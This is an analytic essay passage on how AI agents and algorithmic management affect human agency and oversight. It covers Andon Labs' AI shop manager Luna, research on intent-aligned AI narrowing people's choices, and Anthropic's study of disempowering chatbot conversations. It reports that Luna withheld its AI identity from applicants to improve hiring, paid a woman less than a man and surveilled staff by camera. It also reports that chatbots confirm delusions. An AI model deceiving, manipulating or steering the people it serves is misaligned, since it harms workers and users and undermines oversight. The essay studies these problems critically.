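Luna was mostly a generous boss. Its staff arrived late 27 times, and it gave none of them a formal warning. Huxiu's *好想让AI 来取代我的老板，立刻，马上* (2026) reports that Luna and Mona, an agent that runs a café in Stockholm for the same company, approved all 26 requests for time off. One employee at the shop asked for a day off to attend a friend's graduation. When no colleague could cover the shift, the employee offered to come in after all, but Luna insisted on granting the leave, and the shop stayed closed that day. Another wanted to work every day in May to save for a car. Luna agreed, but the humans had to reverse the decision because the schedule broke local labour law.

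Luna could also be strict. When an employee messaged about stepping out during a shift, Luna ordered them to come straight back, checked the front-door camera and reported a significant performance issue. Another time, according to Success, Luna saw camera footage of an employee looking at a phone during a quiet hour and changed the handbook. Success also reports that Luna set the women's pay $2 an hour below that of the man it hired.

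Applying the four-part test requires identifying the end that the work serves. Luna was instructed to make a profit, and the shop is failing to do so. NDTV reports that its balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months. But Andon Labs wants to demonstrate that AI can hire and manage people, and a loss-making shop serves that purpose as well as a profitable one, as does an employee who is late 17 times. Andon Labs' *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice two weeks after the opening, says that the company could have provided a simulation but chose real employees and "real consequences".

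The staff presumably know most of this by now, since the experiment is public and they can phone their manager from beside the till. Luna told one applicant that it was an AI and had no face, but daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of the lab's own post, says that Luna chose not to tell others when it judged that this would hurt its chances of hiring them. Those applicants were helping to test an AI recruiter without knowing it, which meets the second condition. Once they had the job and knew the truth, only the first and third conditions clearly applied, along with part of the fourth. An employee can get a day off by asking, but probably cannot change the experiment's purpose.

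The workers' view is almost entirely missing. Reporters from Pirate Wires visited the shop and met a part-time employee who had been there since it opened. He confirmed the dismissal, but we don't know whether he sees himself as a shop assistant with an unusual manager or as a research subject. The person who lost the job might describe the "no problem" messages differently, as they may have made the lateness seem acceptable until somebody at the lab asked Luna to look again.

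### Why following someone's intentions may not protect their agency

In the courier's case and at Andon Market, people serve someone else's goal. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that people can also lose agency to an AI system that has no goal of its own and tries only to do what they want. Such a system, which researchers call intent-aligned, chooses the action it predicts the person will judge best, given what she intends.

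Mitelut and colleagues object that this treats her intentions as fixed, when they respond to what the system does. A system that earns approval by satisfying people can improve its results by getting better at fulfilling complicated wishes, or by making those wishes simpler and more predictable. The second is often easier, and nothing in the system's objective rules it out, because the system meets the objective its designers set as long as the person approves of every step.

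Mitelut and colleagues doubt that a person would notice her agency being co-opted, because feeling in control is separate from being in control. According to a leading theory in neuroscience, the brain predicts the result of an action and compares the prediction with what happens. If the two match, the person feels that she caused the result. The comparison can show whether she moved her arm or somebody pushed it, but not where she got the idea of moving it.

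They propose that an AI system should estimate a person's agency separately from how well it is serving her. Their measure adds up the goals open to her, giving each goal a value *f(g)* that reflects both how much it would contribute to her well-being and how able she is to achieve it:

*F = f(g₁) + f(g₂) + … + f(gₙ)*

Before acting, the system would predict the value of *F* after the action. If the action would reduce the value of any goal, the system would apply a penalty to that goal, so that a large gain on one goal could not simply offset a loss on another. The system would then choose the action with the highest total of reward and remaining agency. Mitelut and colleagues do not say how to calculate *f* or how large the penalty should be, and they concede that it may be impossible to do the calculation for everyone an action affects. As a practical substitute, they suggest checking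 proposed actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

Simple simulations illustrate the danger. In the first, a simulated person chooses at random among four options that give 1, 4, 10 or 100 points with probabilities of 100%, 25%, 10% and 1%, respectively. Each option is worth one point on average, so there is no reason to prefer any of them. An AI system observes 10,000 choices and keeps a running estimate of each option's value. Over ten runs, it ranked the options first an average of 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time, respectively. It developed preferences the person did not have, only because estimates of risky options vary more.

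In the next simulation, the value the person places on each option drifts at random, representing the influence of the wider world. The person keeps choosing all four options. When an AI system is added, it recommends the option it estimates the person values most, and each recommendation raises that option's value by 1/200 of the size of the random influence. By the end of the run, the person chooses almost nothing but the recommended option.

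This is less surprising given that the world's random pushes partly cancel, so their combined effect grows only with the square root of their number. After 10,000 steps, they have typically moved a value by about 100 times the size of one push. The AI's pushes are only 1/200 of that size, but they act in a constant direction and add up in full, so 10,000 of them move the value by 50 times the size of one random push. Over the whole run, the AI's influence is therefore of the same order as the world's, and it favours whichever option is already ahead.

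The simulations show that such a loop can narrow a person's choices, but not that real AI systems do this. Mitelut and colleagues chose the strength of the nudge, and their simulated person has no friends, never gets bored and never reconsiders a choice. They also equate agency with keeping options in use, though someone who tries four hobbies and settles on the one she loves has not lost any agency. Their remedy in the simulation is a fixed limit on how far the AI can shift an option's value, which works more or less by definition.

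The argument matters more than the simulations because it reveals a gap in the four-part test. The simulated AI is truthful and has no plan for the person, so it barely meets the first condition. Yet after 10,000 nudges, she endorses a goal she would not have had without the AI. So her endorsement should count only if she would still endorse the goal knowing where it came from.

### What Claude's users hand over

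*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by a researcher at Anthropic, covers 1.5 million user conversations on Claude.ai, the company's consumer chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. It looks for situational disempowerment, in which a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values.

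A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three scales. Reality distortion includes cases where the chatbot confirms that a user's family is spying on him. Value judgement distortion occurs when a user lets the chatbot decide who is right or wrong. Action distortion occurs when a user hands over personal decisions or sends messages that the chatbot wrote. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human ratings they were checked against.

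Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, severe reality distortion potential alone would appear in about 76,000.

The rates varied widely by subject. Including moderate cases, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had some disempowerment potential, compared with about 5% on health and under 1% on software development, which made up about 40% of use.

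Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm, and found that users had acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and taken actions out of line with their values in 0.018%. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that the chatbot drafted and immediately regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me". These percentages are probably too low, because a user who regrets a message has little reason to tell the chatbot. Most people who had come to believe a conspiracy theory continued to believe it.

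The woman who asked about leaving her husband would fit this study better than the four-part test, because Sharma and colleagues consider whether her decision was really hers, not whose end it served. They do not treat all reliance as harmful. A patient who defers to a doctor is not disempowered if the doctor acts in what the patient considers her own best interests, and a driver who can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill but can still live by her values.

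Another of their findings does involve a goal set by the system. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. A company that trained its chatbot on such ratings would reward disempowering behaviour, even though nobody had decided to weaken users' judgement. That is close to the process Mitelut and colleagues feared. But Sharma and colleagues also tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score Claude's answers during training. On 360 artificial prompts written to invite disempowering replies, the model's scoring neither increased nor reduced such replies by much.

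The study has several limits. It covers one chatbot in one week, its authors include employees of the chatbot's maker, and Claude models did the rating. It also treats each conversation separately, so it cannot detect whether a person's choices narrow slowly over months. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the models had changed, the users had changed, or people had become more willing to confide in a chatbot.

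### The objection that all organisations do this

Armies, churches and companies have always set goals for their members, told them only part of the plan and ignored most of their complaints. The officials Weber described worked this way long before computers. Mitelut and colleagues consider a broader version of the objection, that handing over agency in return for a more predictable life may be a normal part of evolution, since single cells gave up their independence to form bodies and people give up some liberties to live safely among others.

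Much of this is true, and the test does not apply only to AI. If an insurer's doctor unknowingly gives medical approval to decisions made to meet a budget target, her agency is co-opted whether software or a junior clerk drafts the letters. The practice is old, but that doesn't make it acceptable, and societies have built protections against it, including trade unions, professional codes and laws on dismissal.

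AI agents can also remove a protection that nobody designed, which is that a plan in a human organisation has to pass through many people before anyone carries it out. The supervisor who hands out a task often knows its purpose, and can refuse, delay or tell somebody. An agent that divides up the work itself doesn't need that supervisor, so fewer people can learn the purpose or object to it. How often this happens is unknown. Andon Market is weak evidence for it, because people at the lab were watching Luna and stepped in.

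Petersson makes a different defence, that the experiment has not shown AI bosses to be more ruthless than human ones or worse for employees. The 26 approved requests for leave support him. Pettit's example of the kind master is the natural reply. Luna's staff benefit from its leniency but do not control it. Andon Labs chooses Luna's model and instructions, and could replace a lenient boss with a strict one overnight.

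## When people become interchangeable

A person in a role is interchangeable when swapping them for another eligible person leaves the outcome unchanged. Andon Labs, for example, could replace the shop's staff almost as easily as it could replace their AI boss. Interchangeability is often good, and airline passengers rely on it when they board without asking who is flying. But swapping people does not show whether the person in the role can stop what the system is doing.

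### Swap, removal and refusal

It takes three tests to find out whether a person has become interchangeable, and each checks whether the outcome changes. In the swap test, another eligible person takes over the role. In the removal test, the role is left empty. In the refusal test, the person stays but turns down a particular task, and the system responds as it normally would, perhaps by asking someone else.

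In the case of the courier with the stolen access card, the agent needs a courier but does not need this one's consent. With no courier at all, the envelope would stay in the locker. If only this courier refuses, the agent hires the next applicant and the envelope still arrives.

A juror in an American federal criminal trial gets the opposite results. The court draws jurors largely at random, so the verdict should not depend much on who serves. If one of the twelve falls ill during deliberations, the judge can let the other eleven decide. But the verdict must be unanimous, so any single juror can prevent a conviction.

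The removal test also requires specifying what happens to the person's step in the process. Suppose the insurer's doctor approves every refusal letter unread, so her judgement has no effect on them, and then she leaves. The same letters go out if the insurer abolishes the approval step, but every letter waits if it keeps the step and leaves her post empty.

Reviewers who always agree may be interchangeable, but they can still be necessary as a group. Suppose two doctors separately read the same 100 refusal letters and both send back the same ten. Either doctor could replace the other, but if neither read the letters, ten people would wrongly lose their treatment. Two doctors who approve all 100 letters unread also agree every time, but the same letters would go out without them. When Mehta and Deshkumar separately judged whether each of 303 RentAHuman listings was relevant to security, they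 disagreed on only 24. Their agreement is a reason to trust the labels, but it isn't a reason to do without people to label the listings.

### What one refusal can stop

Suppose the 29 applicants for a typical RentAHuman listing learn after applying that the job involves something unpleasant, and each would refuse with probability 0.9, independently of the others. One worker is enough, so the job fails only if all 29 refuse. The probability that somebody does it is

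1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95

If nine people in ten find the job unacceptable and there are 29 applicants, the job still goes ahead about 19 times in 20. One applicant's refusal changes the outcome only if the other 28 also refuse, which has a probability of 0.9²⁸, or about 5%.

Now suppose a plan needs ten particular people, all of whom must cooperate, and each refuses with a probability of only 0.1. They block the plan with probability

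1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

These ten people are far more compliant than the 29 applicants, but much more likely to stop what they object to. Each person's refusal decides the outcome whenever the other nine cooperate, which happens about 39% of the time.

Replacements can cancel the power that refusal gains when a plan involves several jobs, as most large plans do. If ten irreplaceable people each refuse with probability 0.9, the chance that all ten cooperate is one in ten billion. If each job instead has its own 29 applicants who refuse at the same rate, the plan has about a 62% chance of succeeding.

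Software that offers a task to one person after another until somebody accepts will end up with someone who doesn't object strongly enough to refuse. Other people's objections hardly matter if one person in the pool will accept. Mehta and Deshkumar found one listing with 7,815 applicants. Even if only one person in a thousand were willing to do a job, a pool of that size would almost certainly include someone who was.

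Refusals do take time, since at a refusal rate of 0.9 it takes ten requests on average to get one acceptance. A human manager who makes those requests in person will hear nine people explain what is wrong with the plan, and may begin to doubt it. A dispatch program that records only "accepted" or "declined" does not keep the explanations, and it may also learn to send similar jobs straight to the people who accepted before.

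"If I don't do it, someone else will" is therefore often true, though it may not settle what a person should do. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart, Bernard Williams describes George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons and hears of a job developing them. If he turns it down, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Williams thought George could still have good reason to refuse, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. But refusing would not protect anyone from the weapons. George also isn't fully interchangeable with the other chemist, since the research would go more slowly if he took the job.

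### When people refuse together

These calculations assume that everyone decides alone, but in a strike people agree to refuse together. Suppose there is an even chance of a strike in which all 29 applicants refuse, and that without a strike each refuses independently with probability 0.9, as before. Each applicant now refuses 95% of the time on average. If all 29 decided independently at that rate, the probability that somebody would still do the job would be about 77%. With an even chance of a strike, it is about 48%.

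Deciding together has the opposite effect when a plan needs everyone. If the ten people who each refuse with probability 0.1 always made the same choice, they would block the plan 10% of the time, compared with 65% if they chose independently. One stubborn person who ignores the others helps here.

Professional codes can have an effect similar to a strike's. In February 2006, California postponed the execution of Michael Morales after two anaesthetists withdrew. Medical associations oppose doctors' participation in executions, and a court had required medical expertise, so the state could not replace the two with just anyone. Other states have nevertheless found doctors willing to take part. A code leaves fewer people willing to do a task and gives members of the profession a common reason to refuse, but if the task needs only one person, a single member who ignores the code is enough for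 it to go ahead.

Hiding a task's purpose also makes people decide alike, but in favor of accepting the task. If none of the 29 applicants knows that an errand is part of a burglary, none of them can refuse it for that reason.

### Ghost work

Software already distributed work this way before AI agents could hire anyone. In *Ghost Work* (2019), Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri use the title phrase for the human labour behind services that seem automatic. In their opening example, a ride-hailing driver has shaved off his beard, so the selfie he takes for a security check no longer matches the photograph on file. The software sends both pictures to a woman in Hyderabad, who decides whether they show the same man. If she says yes, he can pick up his passenger, and neither he nor the passenger learns that she was involved.

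Like the courier, she does work that the system needs but that many other people could do. If she skips her task, the platform offers it to one of them. Without any such workers, the driver would be stuck at the kerb.

Amazon Mechanical Turk is the best-known marketplace for these microtasks, which take seconds or minutes. Customers often give the same item to several workers and keep the majority answer. This catches careless mistakes, but it can also make a worker who notices something the others missed look careless. Customers can also reject work without paying for it. Many accept only workers with a high approval rate, so a worker whose work is rejected can lose future jobs as well as a few cents.

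The pool is less uniform than it looks to customers. Mehta and Deshkumar cite research on Mechanical Turk which found that a small fraction of very active workers completed most of the tasks. If those few left together, customers would notice. Gray and Suri also found that workers who supposedly worked alone helped one another, passing on good tasks and warning of bad customers. Lilly Irani and Six Silberman built a browser extension for this, Turkopticon, which lets workers rate the people who hire them. A bad rating can lead many workers to avoid the same customer, which has some of the effect of a strike even though nobody organized it.

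### Drivers and warehouse workers

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, pay or dismiss workers. *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviews the research on it and lists replacement among the ways employers use it to discipline workers. A platform can immediately replace a worker who underperforms, and the remaining workers know this.

Uber's drivers are the most heavily litigated example. As JURIST recounts, the UK Supreme Court ruled in February 2021 that they were "workers" with a right to the minimum wage, largely because Uber controlled them tightly. According to the judgment, in the period the case covered, the app did not show a driver the destination until he had picked up the passenger. If he refused a fare, the passenger got another car, and if he refused too many, Uber warned him and then logged him out of the app for ten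 minutes. Passengers also rated each trip, and a driver whose average stayed below 4.4 out of 5 could lose his account.

Courts still disagree about whether such drivers are employees or self-employed. JURIST notes that an Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion for similar drivers in January 2026, and that France's highest court reversed its position in July 2025 after Uber changed its app. Drivers' legal status affects whether they can act collectively. Employees in most rich countries may strike, but self-employed people who agree to withhold their services can be accused of running a cartel.

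Software also sets the pay. Binns and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in Britain. After Uber began varying pay from trip to trip in 2023, its median share of the fare rose from about 25% to 29%, and drivers earned less per hour. The drivers volunteered their data, so they may not be typical.

Some drivers have raised fares by refusing rides together, though a driver who refused alone would only have lost a passenger. In 2019 the television station WJLA reported that drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, were switching off their apps at the same time, just before flights landed. The software registered a shortage and raised the fare, and the drivers then switched their apps back on.

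In warehouses, software can measure the gaps between a worker's movements. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, described in a December 2023 decision how the scanners in Amazon's French warehouses flagged an error if a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, and logged any pause of ten minutes or more. Documents that Colin Lecher published in The Verge in 2019 showed that Amazon had dismissed about 300 people at one Baltimore warehouse in roughly a year for low productivity. The system generated warnings and dismissals without a supervisor's input, although Amazon said supervisors could override them.

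Workers have sometimes had to guess what the target was. Since 2022, California has required large warehouse employers to disclose quotas in writing. The state fined Amazon $5.9 million in 2024 for failing to do so at two warehouses. Amazon appealed, saying it had no fixed quotas.

Even a very large employer can run out of replacements. In 2022 Recode published a 2021 internal Amazon memo warning that the company could run out of people to hire for its American warehouses by 2024. Each worker who left had been easy to replace, but thousands of departures together created a problem that management had to discuss. Possible remedies included higher pay, which would help the workers, and more automation, which would reduce the number of workers the company needed.

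### The Personless Corporation

In *Rights, Persons, and Organizations* (1986), the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a company that replaced everyone. *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) retells the story. Rupert Personless and some partners start the Personless Corporation to make small widgets. It grows, hires employees and sells shares to the public. The founders retire, and professional managers take over. Eventually the company buys back all its shares, dismisses its employees and hands management to computers, leaving it with no owners, managers or staff.

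Dan-Cohen argued that this would have little effect on the widgets or on the company's legal status. The company could still enforce its contracts and property rights, would still have to keep its promises, and would even continue to support political candidates and give to local charities. He concluded that an "intelligent machine" was a better metaphor for a corporation than a person. Picturing a machine leads people to examine how the organisation works, which they tend to assume they already know when they picture a person.

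Suppose the last person working in a factory is a night supervisor with the authority to stop the production line. Another supervisor would do the job in the same way, and on an ordinary night the factory would run just as well without one. Her departure matters when something is badly wrong, because she might have stopped the line, refused to restart it or telephoned a journalist. The chance of that may have been small, especially if the company could replace her by morning, but without her nobody inside could do it. A court also loses the last insider it could question or imprison.

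Dan-Cohen assumes that the corporation keeps producing widgets. Reyes notes that the legal scholar Elizabeth Pollman finds a corporation without human involvement implausible, and Andon Market partly supports her view. The shop still needs people behind the till, and it needed people to notice that Luna had forgotten its own rules.

A company with no people in it would also still deal with people outside it. According to *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018), online businesses that run without their owners contract with humans for offline work. A Personless Corporation that hired couriers and cleaners would be a hybrid system in which all the people were outsiders.

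### Companies without members

Dan-Cohen left open how a real company could reach this state under existing law. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, proposed a way. An LLC, or limited liability company, is a common American type of business whose owners, known as members, do not normally have to pay its debts themselves. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

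1. A founder creates an LLC and is its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software determines.
3. The founder transfers the software and any equipment it needs to the company.
4. The founder leaves.

The software can then own property and make contracts through the company, although no legislature has recognised it as a person. The software does not need to be intelligent. Bayern suggests a program that brokers cloud computing, with a lawyer on retainer so that the company does not lose lawsuits by failing to answer them.

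Matthew Scherer, Bayern's main critic on this point, objects to the fourth step. According to Bayern, Scherer argues that courts would not let an LLC continue after its only member had left, because that would defeat the law's purpose even if the wording allowed it. Bayern replies that the founder can avoid the problem by creating two companies, making each a member of the other, and then leaving both, so that each still has a member but no human one. If one American state accepts such companies, Bayern expects the others to recognise them, since states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the place that chartered it.

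On the University of Oxford's law faculty blog, Bayern (2019) asks whether a company with no members really differs from one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously. The refusal calculation supports him. If each of 1,000 members independently has a 0.99 probability of favouring a change, all of them agree about once in 23,000 attempts. Any member can veto a change, so the members can hardly ever take control back from the software.

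LoPucki accepts that the method works, and it alarms him. He expects companies controlled solely by software to do best in crime, because they have no bodies to imprison and no fear of capture. One of his examples is a program that matches assassins with customers and launders its fees through layers of anonymous companies. He argues that states would struggle to prevent this because they compete to sell company charters and often don't know who controls the companies they create.

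His argument is stronger on secrecy than on punishment. A court cannot frighten a program, but it can freeze the company's bank account or order its dissolution, and the police can seize its servers. They first have to find the account and the servers, which is already difficult when people run anonymous companies. Requiring states to find out who controls each company would help whether people or programs run it.

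Other scholars see less novelty. Watson (2021), in *Viewing Artificial Persons in the AI Age Through the Lens of History*, asks whether the future of companies without people arrived long ago. Chesterman (2026) finds both the practical and the moral arguments for giving AI legal personhood insufficient, and thinks existing law can deal with gaps in accountability in the short term. That may be right, but Bayern's method does not require anyone to give AI personhood.

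Argentina's Senate is now debating the question. President Javier Milei has promised "non-human corporations", and his government's bill defines an automated company as one that needs no employees for its ordinary operation. Reports differ on how much human control the original text required. CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* (July 2026) reports that it required a human administrator to oversee the company. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* cites researchers at the University of Buenos Aires who found that it allowed boards made up of AI agents. In August, Patricia Bullrich, the governing party's leader in the Senate, said the party would change the bill to require humans who are responsible for the company.

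Naming a person on a form may not achieve much. Pessarini's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* quotes the lawyer Pablo Serdán, who doubts that a court could easily attribute intent or negligence to a person, even an identified one, when algorithms made the decisions. Anyone willing to sign could fill such a role. The academic proposal behind the bill, by the entrepreneur Emiliano Kargieman, included insurance, an off switch and a human committee that shares liability for harm. Maximiliano Firtman, an AI specialist, complains that the bill specifies none of these.

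### In defence of impersonal roles

Some interchangeability is good, because it makes a decision depend less on who makes it. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that Colombians who sought asylum in one Miami court had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another. An applicant's safety depended on which judge got the case. Weber feared that bureaucracy would reduce people to small cogs, but he also held that officials should apply the rules without regard to the person in front of them. When the outcome depends on which clerk handles a case, that clerk can do favours for friends or demand a bribe.

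Being replaceable also gives workers some freedom. An Uber driver can stay at home with a sick child without asking anyone, because another driver will take the fares. *The Value of Flexible Work* (Chen, Chevalier, Rossi and colleagues, 2019) estimated that drivers benefited more than twice as much from Uber's arrangement as they would from a less flexible one. One of the researchers had worked for Uber, though the basic point is familiar from other jobs. The only person who can run a payroll system has bargaining power but has to stay available even on holiday.

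Like the juror's role, a nurse's role on a well-run hospital ward can be impersonal and still leave room for refusal. If a nurse is ill, a colleague takes her shift and the patients get the same care. But if she refuses to give an injection because the dose looks ten times too high, her colleagues should check the dose before anyone else gives the injection. A dispatch system that responds to every "no" by asking the next person handles her objection the same way as an absence.

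## What a human in the loop must be able to do

People who review software's decisions need information, time, skill, authority and incentive. If any of these is missing, they oversee the software in name only. Much the same things let a nurse stop a dose that is ten times too large. She knows the usual dose, has time to read the label and works on a ward where a refusal makes her colleagues check. If any one of these were missing, the patient would probably get the injection.

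### How a review fails

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, gives a similar list of conditions in its report *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In real cases, reviews have failed because a single condition was missing.

People at the controls can still lack the information they need, as happened when the American destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another ship in August 2017 and ten sailors died. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) recounts that the navigation system displayed which station controlled the steering, but in type so small that neither of the two helmsmen at the controls noticed it was the wrong one.

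The time a reviewer needs depends on the question. The EDPS notes that a person can confirm almost instantly that a photograph shows somebody driving, but needs longer to judge whether the driver is breaking the law. Social media companies often give content moderators a few seconds for each item that software has flagged. That may be enough to see a weapon in a picture, but not to work out whether the picture is a threat or a news report.

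In the Basque Country, judges receive a score for the risk of severe violence by a partner. Judges and police officers often had too little training to interpret the score, and some followed it without question.

In Poland, software sorted unemployed people into three groups between 2014 and 2019, and the group determined how much help each person got. Employment advisers were officially allowed to override the software, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it because they feared questions from their superiors. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin research group, reported in 2019 that advisers had changed less than 1% of the results.

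A reviewer with the power to object may have no reason to use it. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 recruitment and lending professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system built to reduce bias than from a biased one. They also tended to put their company's interests before fairness. Employers can create this bias towards their own interests directly, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme, where targets rewarded staff for the number of debt notices they sent.

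Meeting one condition well does not make up for failing another. An orthopaedic surgeon with an hour to review each refusal letter would still miss a torn cartilage if the insurer's AI agent had not attached the scan.

### Testing the reviewer

How often a reviewer agrees with the software is weak evidence of whether the reviewer is checking its output. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that scores the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. Officers could agree that often because they reviewed each case carefully and the system was nearly always right, or because they accepted its recommendations without looking at the file.

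Airport security uses a better test. Software called Threat Image Projection adds fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and records whether the screener spots them. The insurer could similarly slip 100 refusals it knows are wrong into the doctor's queue. Sending back 80 of them would show that she is reading the files, while approving them all would show that her oversight is nominal.

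Her false alarms matter too. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 draft refusals are wrong. The doctor catches half of the wrong ones, but she also overturns 6% of the 900 correct ones. She removes 50 mistakes and adds 54, so the insurer now makes 104 instead of 100. Whether that is worse depends on how much it matters that 50 people get operations they were entitled to, compared with the insurer making 54 payments it did not owe.

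### Nine reasons for having a person there

Accuracy is only one reason to want a person in the loop. Crootof and colleagues complain that lawmakers who require one rarely say what that person should do. They list nine possible roles, and one person can fill several at once.

| Role | What the insurer's doctor would do in it |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch factual errors, adapt a general rule to an unusual patient, counter a bias in the scores |
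| Resilience | Take over or stop the letters when the software breaks down |
| Justificatory | Give the policyholder reasons for the refusal |
| Dignitary | Show the policyholder respect by having a person consider her case |
| Accountability | Answer for the refusal, legally or morally |
| Stand-in | Serve as proof that the insurer has done something about the risks of automation |
| Friction | Slow the refusals down |
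| Warm body | Keep a job that software might otherwise take |
| Interface | Carry information between the policyholder and the software |

What the doctor must be able to do depends on her role. To correct errors, she must be able to change the result. To justify the decision, she must understand how the software reached it, but she doesn't need the power to change it. To take the blame, as what M. C. Elish calls a moral crumple zone, she only has to be present. To provide friction, she only has to cause a delay, which she can do by leaving every letter on her desk for a day without reading it, though this doesn't improve the decisions.

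People also confuse the roles when they argue for keeping a human in the loop. According to Crootof and colleagues, professionals with an interest in keeping their jobs often argue that they improve accuracy. That may be true, but it can be checked. In Michigan, software named MIDAS accused people of unemployment fraud and began taking their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% in cases a person had reviewed. Many errors remained even with human review, and the reviewers may not account for the whole gap, because the cases they reviewed may have differed from the others.

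### Tracking and tracing

People can also control a system without checking its decisions one by one. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where it referred to the control people ought to keep but had no agreed meaning. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes one. It starts from the observation that someone who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but not in control. It argues that control requires at least two conditions, tracking and tracing.

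A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They borrow the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. Applied to the knee claim, where the relevant fact is whether the policy covers the treatment, tracking requires two things to hold across a wide range of circumstances:

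- if the policy covered the treatment, the insurer would pay;
- if it did not, the insurer would refuse.

Both statements are about what would happen, so a good record is not enough to establish them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that correctly labelled photographs of wolves and huskies. It relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The insurer's score may have a similar flaw. Suppose the policy pays for torn cartilage but not for ordinary wear, and the score ignores scans. If the doctor doesn't look at the scan either, the letter would refuse payment whether or not there was a tear, so a correct refusal would be luck.

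Tracing requires that at least one of the people who design or use the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. She must also understand that others can legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. The term comes from cases such as drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when he hits someone, but his responsibility traces back to his earlier choice to drink.

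The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose the insurer's data scientist knows that the score doesn't include scans, but thinks the doctor is responsible for refusals. The doctor accepts that she is responsible, but thinks the score includes scans. Together they know everything necessary, but neither meets the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who accept responsibility for it but overestimate what it can do. They recommend training as well as legal rules, since making the doctor liable would not correct her mistake about the scans.

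This account allows control from a distance. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if engineers give it a separate lane. The account also allows people to control a system for bad ends. If a commander seeking a military advantage knowingly uses a weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers, the weapon tracks his reasons and the attack traces back to him. He therefore has meaningful control, and he is guilty of a crime.

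The word "relevant" is the condition's weak point. If management sets a refusal threshold to meet a budget, the threshold tracks management's reasons but not the policyholder's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who disagree about values will disagree about whether a system meets the condition. An organisation that wants to use the condition therefore has to state whose reasons its software should follow, and the insurer might be reluctant to do so.

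### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a process at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, that resembles the invented insurer's. In this process, called PxDx (for "procedure to diagnosis"), software compares the test or treatment on a bill with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna accepts it. When the two do not match, the claim goes to a company doctor for rejection. Former employees said the doctors signed these rejections in batches without opening the patients' files. One said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

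Company documents showed that the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor rejected 121,000, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed.

These doctors had medical training, and their signatures had legal force. But by this account they lacked the information in the files and the time to read it, and Cigna gave them a reason not to try by sending them monthly scorecards of how quickly they had cleared cases. The same claims would have been rejected without the doctors, but Cigna needed their signatures because many American states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Of the nine roles, theirs seems closest to the stand-in.

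Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, which the system approves automatically when the codes are correct. It also pointed out that the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care, but patients do get the bill when a claim is rejected.

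Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who helped build the system, agreed that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. His defence was that the list identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse, and that reviewing each by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. On his account, his team made the medical judgement when it wrote the list. That is a reasonable way to control a system if the list matches the right reasons for refusing a claim.

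Cigna refused to pay for Nick van Terheyden's $350 vitamin D test as medically unnecessary, although the test had confirmed a deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. He could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found that the test was justified. ProPublica found a Cigna document estimating that only 5% of patients would appeal.

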